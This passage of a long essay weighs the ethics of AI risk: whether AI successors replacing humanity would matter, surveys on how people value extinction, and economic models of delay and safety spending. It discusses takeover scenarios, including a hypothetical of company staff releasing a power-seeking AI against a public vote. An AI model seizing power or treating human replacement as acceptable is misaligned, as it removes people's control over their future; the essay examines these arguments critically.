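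Suspending judgment might instead mean having no idea whether the distant future would be better with humans or with AI successors. Someone in that position could reasonably ignore the distant future and decide by the effects on people alive now, which is close to what Barnett does. But there is also a case for keeping humans in charge while we find out. Surviving humans who learn that AIs would have wonderful lives can still create them, whereas nobody can bring humanity back if AIs replace us and turn out to feel nothing. Barnett's best answer is that surviving humans might entrench their own power and never create the better civilisation. That could happen, but it is less certain to be permanent than extinction.

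### Consciousness

If AIs felt nothing, their civilisation would contain no pleasure or pain, however advanced it became. Bostrom has called such a world "a Disneyland without children".

Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) that sophisticated AIs will probably be conscious, even if they don't share our goals. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. Leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information. On global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when it is available to many parts of the mind at once, and a computer might be able to share information in the same way.

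The octopus is good evidence that brains very different from ours can be conscious. But octopuses are living animals with nerve cells and bodies that can be hurt, so they provide little evidence about whether computers can be conscious. Theories of consciousness are more relevant, though researchers still disagree about which is right.

Barnett adds that doubt about AI consciousness doesn't settle the matter, because AIs might have richer experiences than we do. If AIs had a 70% chance of being conscious, their civilisation would have to be worth about 1.4 times as much as ours, assuming they were conscious, to have the same expected value. We have no good way to judge whether it would be worth that much.

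Barnett also has a reply that doesn't depend on consciousness. Preference utilitarians care about whether beings get what they want, and an AI could have goals without feeling anything. One critic asked whether a thermostat, or a plant that grows towards the light, also has preferences. Barnett expects AIs to have far more complex preferences than either, because businesses will want systems that can act like people. That answers the thermostat objection, but it doesn't explain why satisfying a preference matters if nobody feels satisfied or disappointed.

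Even conscious successors might have terrible lives. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Bostrom warn that businesses might keep deleting outdated minds and replacing them with newer ones, leaving huge numbers with very short lives. People who accept the procreation asymmetry would have a strong reason to prevent a civilisation of miserable AIs.

### What the successors would want

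*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks people are too quick to compare AIs with children. He says we could equally compare them with companies, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe to maximise its profits.

Barnett replies that a strange goal doesn't make a life worthless. A person may get pleasure from buying a luxury watch, and a conscious AI might get as much from making a paperclip. Barnett also expects AIs to pick up many human ideas about what matters, since they learn largely from human writing. But he accepts that an AI can understand what people value without valuing it. An AI could also pursue a goal very effectively without enjoying its success.

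A critic argued that most of the value in the future would come from beings who set out to create good lives, and very little from the side effects of ordinary business. He thought even two civilisations with this aim might disagree about which experiences are best, so one could easily be 100 times less valuable by the other's standards. If he is right, q could be as low as 0.01 even when the AIs are conscious and mean well.

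Barnett doubts that humans would do much better. Few people are utilitarians, and most would spend their wealth on themselves and their families. People also breed animals for meat and protect wild land that could hold data centres running happy AIs. The critic replied that a minority might be enough. If 90% of people wanted beautiful land on Earth and 10% wanted to fill distant galaxies with good lives, the minority could buy most of the computing power cheaply.

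Another critic used a simple model in which there are a million possible sets of values and humans hold 1,000 of them, including yours. An AI that weighted all human values equally would give yours a weight of one in 1,000. An AI whose values were drawn at random from the whole million would give yours an average weight of one in a million.

Barnett objected that each new human generation also forms its values anew, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. The critic expected his values to be closer to those of future humans than to those of an AI. This seems likely, and it gives him a reason to prefer a human future by his own standards, but it doesn't show that the AIs would have less well-being.

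### Whether delay would change the outcome

AIs might eventually run the world even if the first superintelligence harms nobody. Barnett therefore thinks advocates of delay must show that delay would permanently improve the future, not merely postpone AIs taking over.

Suppose that AIs will replace humanity in 2040, or in 2050 if governments impose a ten-year delay, and that the same kind of AI will take over either way. The delay gives people ten more years but makes almost no difference to a civilisation that lasts for billions of years. But if researchers use those ten years to learn how to build AIs that are happy and treat people well, the delay could improve everything that follows.

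One reader suggested using a delay to give AIs more cooperative instincts and develop better ways for them to settle disputes. Barnett agreed that a short, well-used delay with no other downsides might help. But he expects an actual delay to require heavy surveillance and coercion, and thinks people might use it to entrench their own prejudices or their power over AIs. He would rather offer AIs legal rights and a peaceful place in society.

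These are good reasons to doubt that delay would help, but on the total view, even a slightly better chance of a good successor could be worth more than the resources lost by waiting. A critic estimated that developing AI a year earlier would increase the resources it could eventually use by about one part in 10 billion. Barnett doubts that the benefit of delay would last, but an AI able to defend its goals might keep them for a very long time, so its builders could have an unusually lasting influence.

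### Three views of extinction

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. Going extinct is the process in which people die out, and being extinct is the state of the world afterwards. Almost everyone agrees that it would be bad if the process involved suffering or early deaths. People disagree about whether the absence of humans afterwards would also be bad:

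- On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the process that causes it.
- On further-loss views, the absence of humanity is bad as well.
- On pro-extinctionist views, the world would be better without humans, although most people who hold these views reject killing anyone to bring this about.

Torres imagines one superintelligence that attacks humanity and another that persuades everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children.

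| View | AI kills everyone | AI persuades everyone to have no children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and deaths | Not bad, if the process harms nobody |
| Further-loss | Terrible, often mostly because of what is lost afterwards | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | Terrible while it happens, but better afterwards | Good |

Torres, who leans towards an equivalence view, adds that extinction could involve a special kind of suffering. After most disasters, people can comfort one another with the thought that it isn't the end of the world. If they knew everyone was about to die, they would lose that comfort, along with the hope that their children or their work would outlive them.

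AI successors would make no difference on an equivalence view, because they couldn't undo the deaths. On further-loss views, whether they would make a difference depends on what else is lost. An AI civilisation might finish our scientific theories, contain plenty of happiness and even remember us. But if the loss includes human friendship, jokes and family celebrations, successors who cared about none of these could not make up for it. Pro-extinctionists who want an end to suffering would gain little if AIs suffered in our place.

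The word "extinction" can hide this disagreement, as it could in the symposium on existential choices. Torres notes that the definitions of humanity used by Bostrom and by Greaves and MacAskill could also cover AIs. Two people who want to prevent human extinction may therefore disagree about whether to build AIs that would replace biological humans.

### Digital minds that need less

Giving AIs' interests the same weight as ours could harm humans even if no AI attacked us. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources, and they describe nine ways digital minds might be super-beneficiaries. Such minds could cost less to run, think thousands of times faster, feel more intense pleasure, have desires that are very easy to satisfy, or copy themselves in moments.

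Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, providing 120 times as much life. If each month of life were equally good, anyone who wanted to maximise well-being would give the energy to the digital minds. On the total view, the same reasoning applies to future people as well as the living. The argument for protecting an enormous future could also support filling it with AIs instead of our descendants.

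Someone with a person-affecting view can avoid part of this problem by not creating super-beneficiaries. But once they exist, they have interests too. A government that paid everyone the same basic income could soon run out of money if digital minds multiplied quickly. If each digital mind also had a vote, they could easily outvote humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying, and argue that we would probably accept similar limits for ourselves if people could produce a baby every few minutes.

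They also propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. On the total view, this would be about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. It might also be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because an advanced civilisation would be so rich. If it controlled the 10 trillion stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the human share would be a billion stars, or one for every eight people now alive.

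The agreement would be hard to sustain, since humans would be in the position of Hume's weak creatures. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to protect us. This might work, but they acknowledge that there may be something wrong with designing minds to consent to an arrangement that benefits their makers.

### The opposite worry about utilitarians

Barnett thinks many effective altruists are too attached to the human species. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that utilitarians at AI companies aren't attached enough. If AIs could be much happier than people, a strict utilitarian might let them replace us. The commentary compares the 0.01% share to a terrarium and argues that utilitarians would choose the AIs over people if they could not protect both.

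In one example, the public votes to keep humans in control of AI. Utilitarians at a company think human control will prevent a vast number of happy AI lives, so they release a system that can take power. They don't want humans to die out, but they accept that risk.

This is a fair warning about what the total view could justify, but the evidence that people at AI companies would act on it is much weaker. The commentary relies partly on personal and professional ties to effective altruism, and concedes that perhaps none of the people it names want human extinction. It also cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior, and that another 5% would accept it because they think AIs would be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, but even a small minority could matter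 if it included people who control a powerful system.

*Suicidal Compassion* recommends giving more weight to people we have closer connections with. That would protect humans from a purely impartial calculation, but it might also give a familiar AI assistant more weight than a stranger on another continent. Shulman and Bostrom make the same point about AIs that become part of our social lives.

### How the verdict changes

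The table shows how bad it would be for AI to kill everyone, depending on whether future people count and whether AI successors do. The percentage points are the reduction in risk that would justify a year's delay, assuming humanity's future would contain 100 trillion people if AI did not kill everyone. An AI could count among the living only if it was already conscious at the time of the decision. The bottom row also assumes that successors created later would not be miserable.

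| | AI successors count | AI successors don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Future people count equally | 8 billion deaths, plus or minus the difference in value between the two futures; the required reduction could be tiny, or no reduction could justify delay | 8 billion deaths and the loss of the whole future; 0.00006 points |
| Only the living count | 8 billion deaths; 0.8 points | 8 billion deaths; 0.8 points |

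## What living people want for themselves and for the future

If only living people count, AI successors don't affect the verdict, but living people's wishes might. In an objection to Bostrom's model, Kulveit argued that people also want the world not to end. How much this wish should change a policy that serves living people depends on how many of them share it and what they would give up for it.

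### A world that ends after your death

In *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. (By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after one's own death.) He thinks very few people would be indifferent just because they would already be dead. Most would be deeply dismayed, and many would lose interest in what they are doing now.

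Scheffler gives the example of a cancer researcher who works happily even though she knows she may die long before anyone finds a cure. If she learned that everyone else would die soon after her, she would have much less reason to continue, because even a cure found tomorrow would help people only briefly. Much of science, politics and building depends on the future in the same way. Writers might feel the loss of their future readers, and couples might not want children who would die within a month of them. Scheffler expects comfort and pleasure to be affected least.

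Some of this dismay is about the early deaths of people we love. To exclude those deaths, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Everyone can still live to old age, but humanity will end when the last of them dies. James's characters become apathetic and lose interest even in sex. Scheffler doesn't insist on these details, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them, and stop caring about them.

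Scheffler argues that people's selfishness has limits, because in some ways it matters more to us that strangers come into existence than that we and the people we love survive. Everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis, but universal infertility would cause a crisis worldwide.

Perhaps this only shows that people hate having their expectations upset. We grow up knowing that we will die, whereas most of the people in the infertile world grew up expecting humanity to last. Scheffler replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start. He may be right, but his evidence is a novel and his own sense of how people would react. He admits he is speculating and doesn't claim that everyone shares these attitudes. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture”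 is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning might survive in both of Scheffler's cases. A nurse who eases a patient's pain does something worthwhile whether or not anyone will be alive in a hundred years.

The comparison with ordinary death is also weaker evidence than it seems. People stay calm about their mortality partly because they can't do much about it, and they spend a great deal on medicine when it can help. Scheffler's claim about what keeps people motivated doesn't imply that most of them would die tonight to prevent universal infertility.

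### How extinction would harm the living

If Scheffler is right, extinction would harm people alive now in more ways than by killing them. An AI that killed everyone without warning would also destroy what they had worked for, though it would not cause decades of apathy first. Nobody would ever use the cancer researcher's results, for example. People who knew that a launch was dangerous might also lose motivation while they waited for it.

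We can add this harm to the break-even rule. Suppose people cared about humanity's survival exactly as much as about their own. Extinction would then be twice as bad for each of them, and the exchange rate would fall from 0.8 points to about 0.4. If they cared a tenth as much, it would fall only to 0.7. If they cared ten times as much, it would fall to 0.07. (These figures are illustrative and assume a low starting risk.)

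Even a reduction of 0.07 points is more than a thousand times what the total view requires when the future could hold 100 trillion people. The weight of living people's wishes is limited by their number, 8 billion, and needn't grow with the number of people who might live later.

A very long life might weaken the wish for later generations. If the researcher expected to live for 1,400 years, she could hope to see the cure herself and watch it help people for centuries. Her readers and colleagues would still be alive too. So the concern for later generations that makes people cautious before a launch might matter less to them if the launch succeeds.

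Scheffler returned to the subject in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), where he gives four kinds of reasons to care. Some of the value of our own activities depends on humanity's survival. Many of us love humanity. We also value things that would disappear with it, such as graceful dancing and close friendship. Lastly, he thinks future people depend on us to exist and we depend on them for our lives to have their full value.

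Contractarians say that people not yet conceived have nothing to offer us. One reply would be that we and they depend on each other. I suspect few contractarians would accept this, because people not yet conceived can't withhold what they offer. But mutual dependence does suggest that self-interested people have more reason to protect the future than the contractarian argument allows.

In her review of the book, Greaves thinks it would be "somewhat grotesque" to protect quadrillions of people because their existence makes us feel better about our own lives. Scheffler denies that he means this, but she then finds it hard to see what his first reason adds to the others. She also complains that saying we love humanity mostly describes our concern for its future, rather than explaining why we should care. This is a fair criticism of a moral theory, but a government that wants to serve the living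 mainly needs evidence of what they do care about.

### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked the public a version of Parfit's question about the two wars. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked these from best to worst in that order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers classified participants who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

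Other participants saw different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, which is close to Scheffler's infertile world. A third version added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth promised that any surviving humanity would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad among 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students. (It leaves out participants who didn't rank the outcomes in the expected order.)

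| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| Kills people, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| Kills people, with a utopia if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit correctly predicted most people's answer to the plain question. The zebra result is the oddest, since more people found the loss of the last fifth of a species uniquely bad when the species was zebras than when it was humans. Schubert and colleagues' explanation is that people think first of the human victims, and a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity already includes most of them. They also put the question to people who regard reducing existential risk as the most important cause. Of the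 28 who gave the expected ranking and then answered the plain version, 24 found extinction uniquely bad.

The sterility version gives Scheffler only modest support. Fewer than half of the British participants thought the second step, from 80% of people being sterile to everyone being sterile, was the bigger one, even though only universal sterility would prevent humanity from continuing. The American figure was not clearly different from the figure for the version with deaths. However, participants judged how bad the outcomes were, not whether they would still want to go to work.

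Barnett fairly cites this research as evidence that most people are not longtermists, but the plain question counts people as finding extinction uniquely bad only if they give the future very great weight. Suppose a participant counts deaths equally and adds something for the loss of humanity's future. In a world of 8 billion, 6.4 billion people die in the first step and 1.6 billion in the second. She will judge the second step worse only if she thinks losing the future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths. If she thought it as bad as 4 billion deaths, she would be counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, even though she clearly cares about it a great deal.

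Schubert and colleagues warn, just after the lines Barnett quotes, that these answers may not be people's considered views. People who did better on a test of careful thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and so were those who read the reminder. Barnett replies that nobody can know what people would want after reflection. I think he is partly right, because the reminder pushed participants in only one direction. A reminder of the children and parents among the dead might have pushed them the other way.

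People's expectations of the future seem to matter as much as how often they think about it. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that 78% thought extinction would be bad, and that people who expected a better future thought extinction would be worse. On average, participants expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. If they came to expect a utopia, many might want humanity to continue much more than they do now. They might also be more eager to live long enough to see it.

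### Whether people think happy lives add value

Most people don't seem to agree with Narveson's slogan that we are neutral about making happy people. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants in all, on how ordinary people judge populations of different sizes and levels of happiness. In two of them, participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones.

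In Schubert's smaller survey, support for the first of these claims was weaker. When asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, participants gave an average rating of 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), barely above the midpoint of 4.

People's other answers don't fit neatly into any theory. Caviola and his colleagues found that participants preferred populations with higher total well-being and also those with higher average well-being. Their concern for the average even led them to favour adding suffering people to a miserable world, as long as the newcomers suffered less than everyone else. Participants gave more weight to the total when prompted to reflect.

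In *The psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of the research, one participant warns against simply accepting such reactions as guides to what is right. They also don't reliably show what people would give up. Someone may sincerely think it good that a happy stranger will be born in 2150 and still not want to die of cancer in 2030 to make that birth more likely.

### How much people would give up to prevent extinction

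Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) address this question more directly by asking about priorities in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They surveyed 185 Americans in 2022, 143 Chinese people in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024. In each sample, 66% to 70% said human extinction within about a century would be bad, fewer than 10% said it would be good, and the rest, more than a fifth, thought it neither good nor bad.

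The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. The first two are about more than the deaths. This fits Scheffler's view that people want what they value to outlast them, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they care only about their own welfare.

But people give extinction a lower priority when they have to rank it against other aims. In the first American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In the second, participants ranked eight aims, and reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

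People gave it this low ranking even though they thought extinction was possible. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. The median American said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

Those last figures show how people would prioritize spending, not how much risk they would accept from AI. Someone who would fund hospitals before reducing a 10% risk of extinction hasn't agreed that a company may create a new 10% risk, and she might be furious if it did.

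People's priorities were also hard to shift. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them how high the risk to a city of a million people would have to be to become the top priority. With this question first, the typical participant required an extinction risk of 9.5%, rather than 20%, to make it the top priority, but the question didn't clearly change how participants ranked extinction against other problems. In another experiment, with 568 people, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value lowered participants' estimates of extinction risk but didn't change their priorities either.

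Perhaps people doubt that money would help, even though 92% of the first sample said that humanity could do something to reduce the risk. Or perhaps they feel that helping people who suffer now comes first. Coleman and colleagues say they didn't examine this second possibility closely, although it matters most here.

All these surveys took place before April 2024, and they asked about extinction in general, with AI as only one possible cause. To find out whether living people would take the gamble in Bostrom's model, researchers would have to ask them about it directly. They might ask whether people would accept a 5% chance that everyone dies next year in return for a 95% chance of centuries of good health, then vary the numbers. They could also tell half the participants that humanity would continue whatever happened to the people now alive. The difference between the two groups would show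 how much of their caution was for themselves and how much was for the future. Häggström's doubt that most people would accept even a 1% risk is plausible, but answers about transport and hospitals can't confirm it.

### What people's behaviour shows

Barnett thinks behaviour is better evidence than surveys. People around the world are having fewer children. They discount the future heavily when they manage their own money. Political arguments are nearly always about the living, and climate policy, the main exception, has not stopped emissions from rising. He accepts that people have "some concern" for the future of humanity, but says this concern would have to be very strong to outweigh their interest in whether they get Alzheimer's or whether their parents die.

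Low birth rates are weak evidence that people don't care whether humanity continues, because people often fail to provide things they want when each of them can leave the job to others. A couple who stop at one child know that their choice doesn't endanger the species. They may want humanity to continue as much as anyone while leaving it to other people to have large families. Climate change is similar, because a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and gets only a small part of the benefit.

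How people handle money is poor evidence of how much they care about the future. People who save too little for retirement are neglecting their own old age, but we don't conclude that they don't mind being poor at 80. If we did take their impatience at face value, it would also count against the case for developing AI quickly, because someone who hardly cares about her life in 30 years has little reason to risk dying now for the chance to live another thousand years.

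Barnett's case is stronger on politics. Commenting on Bostrom's paper, Habryka argued that governments do care about people not yet conceived, because they plan for the climate decades ahead and for nuclear waste over centuries. He thought they mostly neglect the distant future because they can't predict it, and that extinction is the rare case in which they can. He was confident that practically any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone alive led a happy life. This argument applies Scheffler's test to politicians instead of cancer researchers.

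Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the people they now govern. He added that they may even do future generations more harm than good, since they borrow heavily to pay for present consumption. He thought his former institute in Oxford had achieved very little in its efforts to get British policymakers to consider future generations a little more. He claims only that "benefit current citizens" describes governments better than "benefit all possible future people equally", not that they follow any one moral theory.

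That seems right as a description of governments. But Habryka had not said that they value everyone equally, and he pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Bostrom's main model requires that indifference. A voter who would rather have a new hospital than a safer nuclear dump may still be horrified by the thought of human extinction.

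Barnett has a better reply to this than Bostrom does. He says that if people care mostly about those now alive, a policy that serves their wishes will be much the same as one that serves their welfare. He is right if they care about humanity's survival a tenth as much as about their own, since the exchange rate barely changes. But if they care half as much, the rate falls to about 0.5 points, and a year's delay that cuts the risk by 0.6 points becomes worthwhile. We can't learn from birth rates or budgets which of these weights is closer to the truth, because neither involves a choice between a longer life and the survival of the species.

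### Despair about ageing

How much risk people accept may also depend on whether they see any other way to avoid dying of old age. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) suggests that hopelessness about ageing makes people more tolerant of the risks of AI, and that real progress against ageing would make them less so. He says he has often heard people argue that superintelligence might kill us but that ageing certainly will.

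Wood calls this a hypothesis. It is untested, and he supports it with conversations, not data. He also has an interest in it as the part-time executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which is raising money for the mouse experiments he recommends as a way to reduce the risk from AI.

The experiments combine several treatments that repair the damage of ageing. They aim to at least double the remaining lifespan of ordinary 18-month-old mice, which would normally live to about 30 months. A first project with four treatments fell short of this, and the next will use eight. Wood thinks a convincing result would persuade people that medicine can defeat ageing without superintelligence, so they could be patient.

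Wood might be right about some people. Bostrom's model already implies that the living should accept less risk if medicine lowers their death rate, and some people probably reason that way. But Wood concedes that AI developers also want money and prestige, and that governments compete for power. These motives don't depend on results in mice. His timetable is also a problem, because he thinks success is more likely in a later project that might finish by the end of 2030, and treatments for people would take years more.

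Progress could also have the opposite effect. Wood expects researchers to use today's AI to analyse the results, so a breakthrough might look like proof of what AI can do for medicine and make people want more powerful AI sooner. Researchers could test this by showing half of a large sample credible news of progress against ageing, then asking everyone how great a risk of extinction they would accept for a cure.

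## How much safety is worth to the living, in money and in delay

Surveys about extinction haven't shown how much risk people would accept for a cure. But people reveal something about how much they value safety when they buy a smoke alarm or ask for higher pay to do a dangerous job.

Suppose 10,000 people each face a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $10 million, which on average would save one of them. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money against small risks, not a price at which anyone would agree to die. Governments use it to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

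### Paying to prevent catastrophes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They want an argument that a democratic government could use. Most voters care only to a limited degree about whether future generations exist, and if a government treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss, it would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk.

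"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of risk over the next century: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 17% chance of at least one such disaster in a century, or 1.85% in a decade. On these figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

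Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year American programme of vaccines, pathogen detection, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Its value to Americans works out as follows:

1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people gives each American a 5/9 chance of dying, so the programme lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 points.
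2. Across 330 million people, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At the lowest official value of $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive now. The programme is therefore worth its cost even without counting the benefit to foreigners and future people.

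The main weakness is that the risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment, not a measurement. Shulman and Thornley call it a low bar and think 0.5 points is more likely. The programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points on the harsh assumptions above, and at about 0.025 points with the main official value of life and a discount rate of 3%.

Most of the money would go towards guarding against pandemics. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised spending. Under the same harsh assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it had one chance in 65,000 of preventing a catastrophe.

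Shulman and Thornley don't extend this argument to every precaution. They say a strongly longtermist government would burden living people with very cautious regulation of technology, which might deprive them of cures for diseases. They also claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. That is more plausible for spending, where the cheapest measures probably provide much of the benefit, than for delay. A longtermist would accept a ten-year delay that lowered the risk by one percentage point, even though the delay would not be worth it to people alive now.

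### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones compares the risk of extinction with what people could gain from AI. He first supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use, and asks how long people should use it.

How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, they should use it for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times as rich and would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that well-being has a ceiling no income can exceed, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't use the AI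 at all in either case. Jones says both yearly risks are "completely made up".

In his second model, the risk occurs only once, when people adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. The parameter γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

| Value of extra consumption | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% |
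| Falls faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Falls faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%. Halving the death rate would justify far more risk than making people rich, because in this model longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra goods do.

Halving the death rate accounts for most of the 29% figure. Jones discounts future well-being by 1% a year and assumes that 1% of people die each year, so a steady benefit loses 2% of its value each year. Over all future years, it is worth 50 times its first-year value. If AI halves the death rate, the benefit loses only 1.5% a year and is worth about 67 times its first-year value. Giving up a certain 50 for a chance at 67 breaks even when the chance of success is 75%, so halving the death rate alone justifies a 25% risk. Faster growth adds the other four points.

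Bostrom's now-or-never threshold of 97% was far higher, mainly because he assumed a much larger gain in years. Jones's model only doubles life expectancy, from 100 to 200 years, and discounts the extra years.

Jones also gives the future more weight by discounting it less. The acceptable risk then falls if AI doesn't lower death rates, as a longtermist would expect, but it rises above 90% if AI halves death rates and brings infinite consumption. Longer lives mean that more people are alive at any time, and with so little discounting, the value of that gain adds up almost without limit.

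This happens only because, in the model, a society that refuses the gamble never gets longer lives. If the society could wait 50 years for safer AI, a planner who cared about the distant future would choose to wait. Jones acknowledges that delay might be better while safety work is still lowering the risk, but he leaves it out of the model. An Effective Altruism Forum post, also called *The AI Dilemma*, extends the model to include pauses. Its author reported an error in the code in August 2025, and in the corrected version, pausing is best in some cases.

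### Spending to make AI safer

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that people will build advanced AI anyway and works out how much they should spend on making it less dangerous. Jones draws a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's economic output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large as that mortality rate.

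In the model, people give up some consumption for about ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The baseline assumptions are:

- The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything.
- Half of that risk is impossible to remove at any price.
- Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest.
- A life is worth $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.
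- Future generations count for nothing.

The March 2025 draft concludes that people should spend 15.8% of output every year. The table shows how the figure changes when one assumption changes.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of output each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
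| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people equal in number to the living also count | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of output. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

These figures are too high by Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000 costs each person about $88,000 over ten years. In the baseline case, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person.

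The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The draft measures the value of a life in single years of consumption, but measures the spending in ten-year periods, so ten years of sacrifice count as one. With both in the same units, the same shares of output go with risks ten times as high. Spending 15.8% would then be right for a risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. At the baseline risk of 1%, the living should spend nothing, and spending only becomes worthwhile above a risk of about 2.4%. (This check is separate arithmetic and doesn't appear in Jones's paper. The averages from his simulations have the same problem.)

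Jones still says in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most scenarios. That may be right if the danger is as great as AI researchers believe. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But at a risk of 1%, his conclusion holds only if spending is much more effective than his baseline assumes.

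Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion of spending, about 1.4% of one year's American output, to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the same sum would lower it by about 0.005 points. The difference may be partly because vaccines and arms control work better than AI safety research. But neither paper has data on how much a given sum lowers the risk, and a twentyfold difference in that number is enough to determine whether the living should spend a great deal or nothing.

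### The price of a year

The value of a statistical life also gives a rough price for delay. If safe AI would prevent all ordinary deaths, a year's delay exposes each person to about a 0.8% chance of dying. At $10 million a life, that risk is equivalent to losing about $78,000, nearly a year's output per person in the United States. By comparison, the $400 billion programme would cost each American about $1,200.

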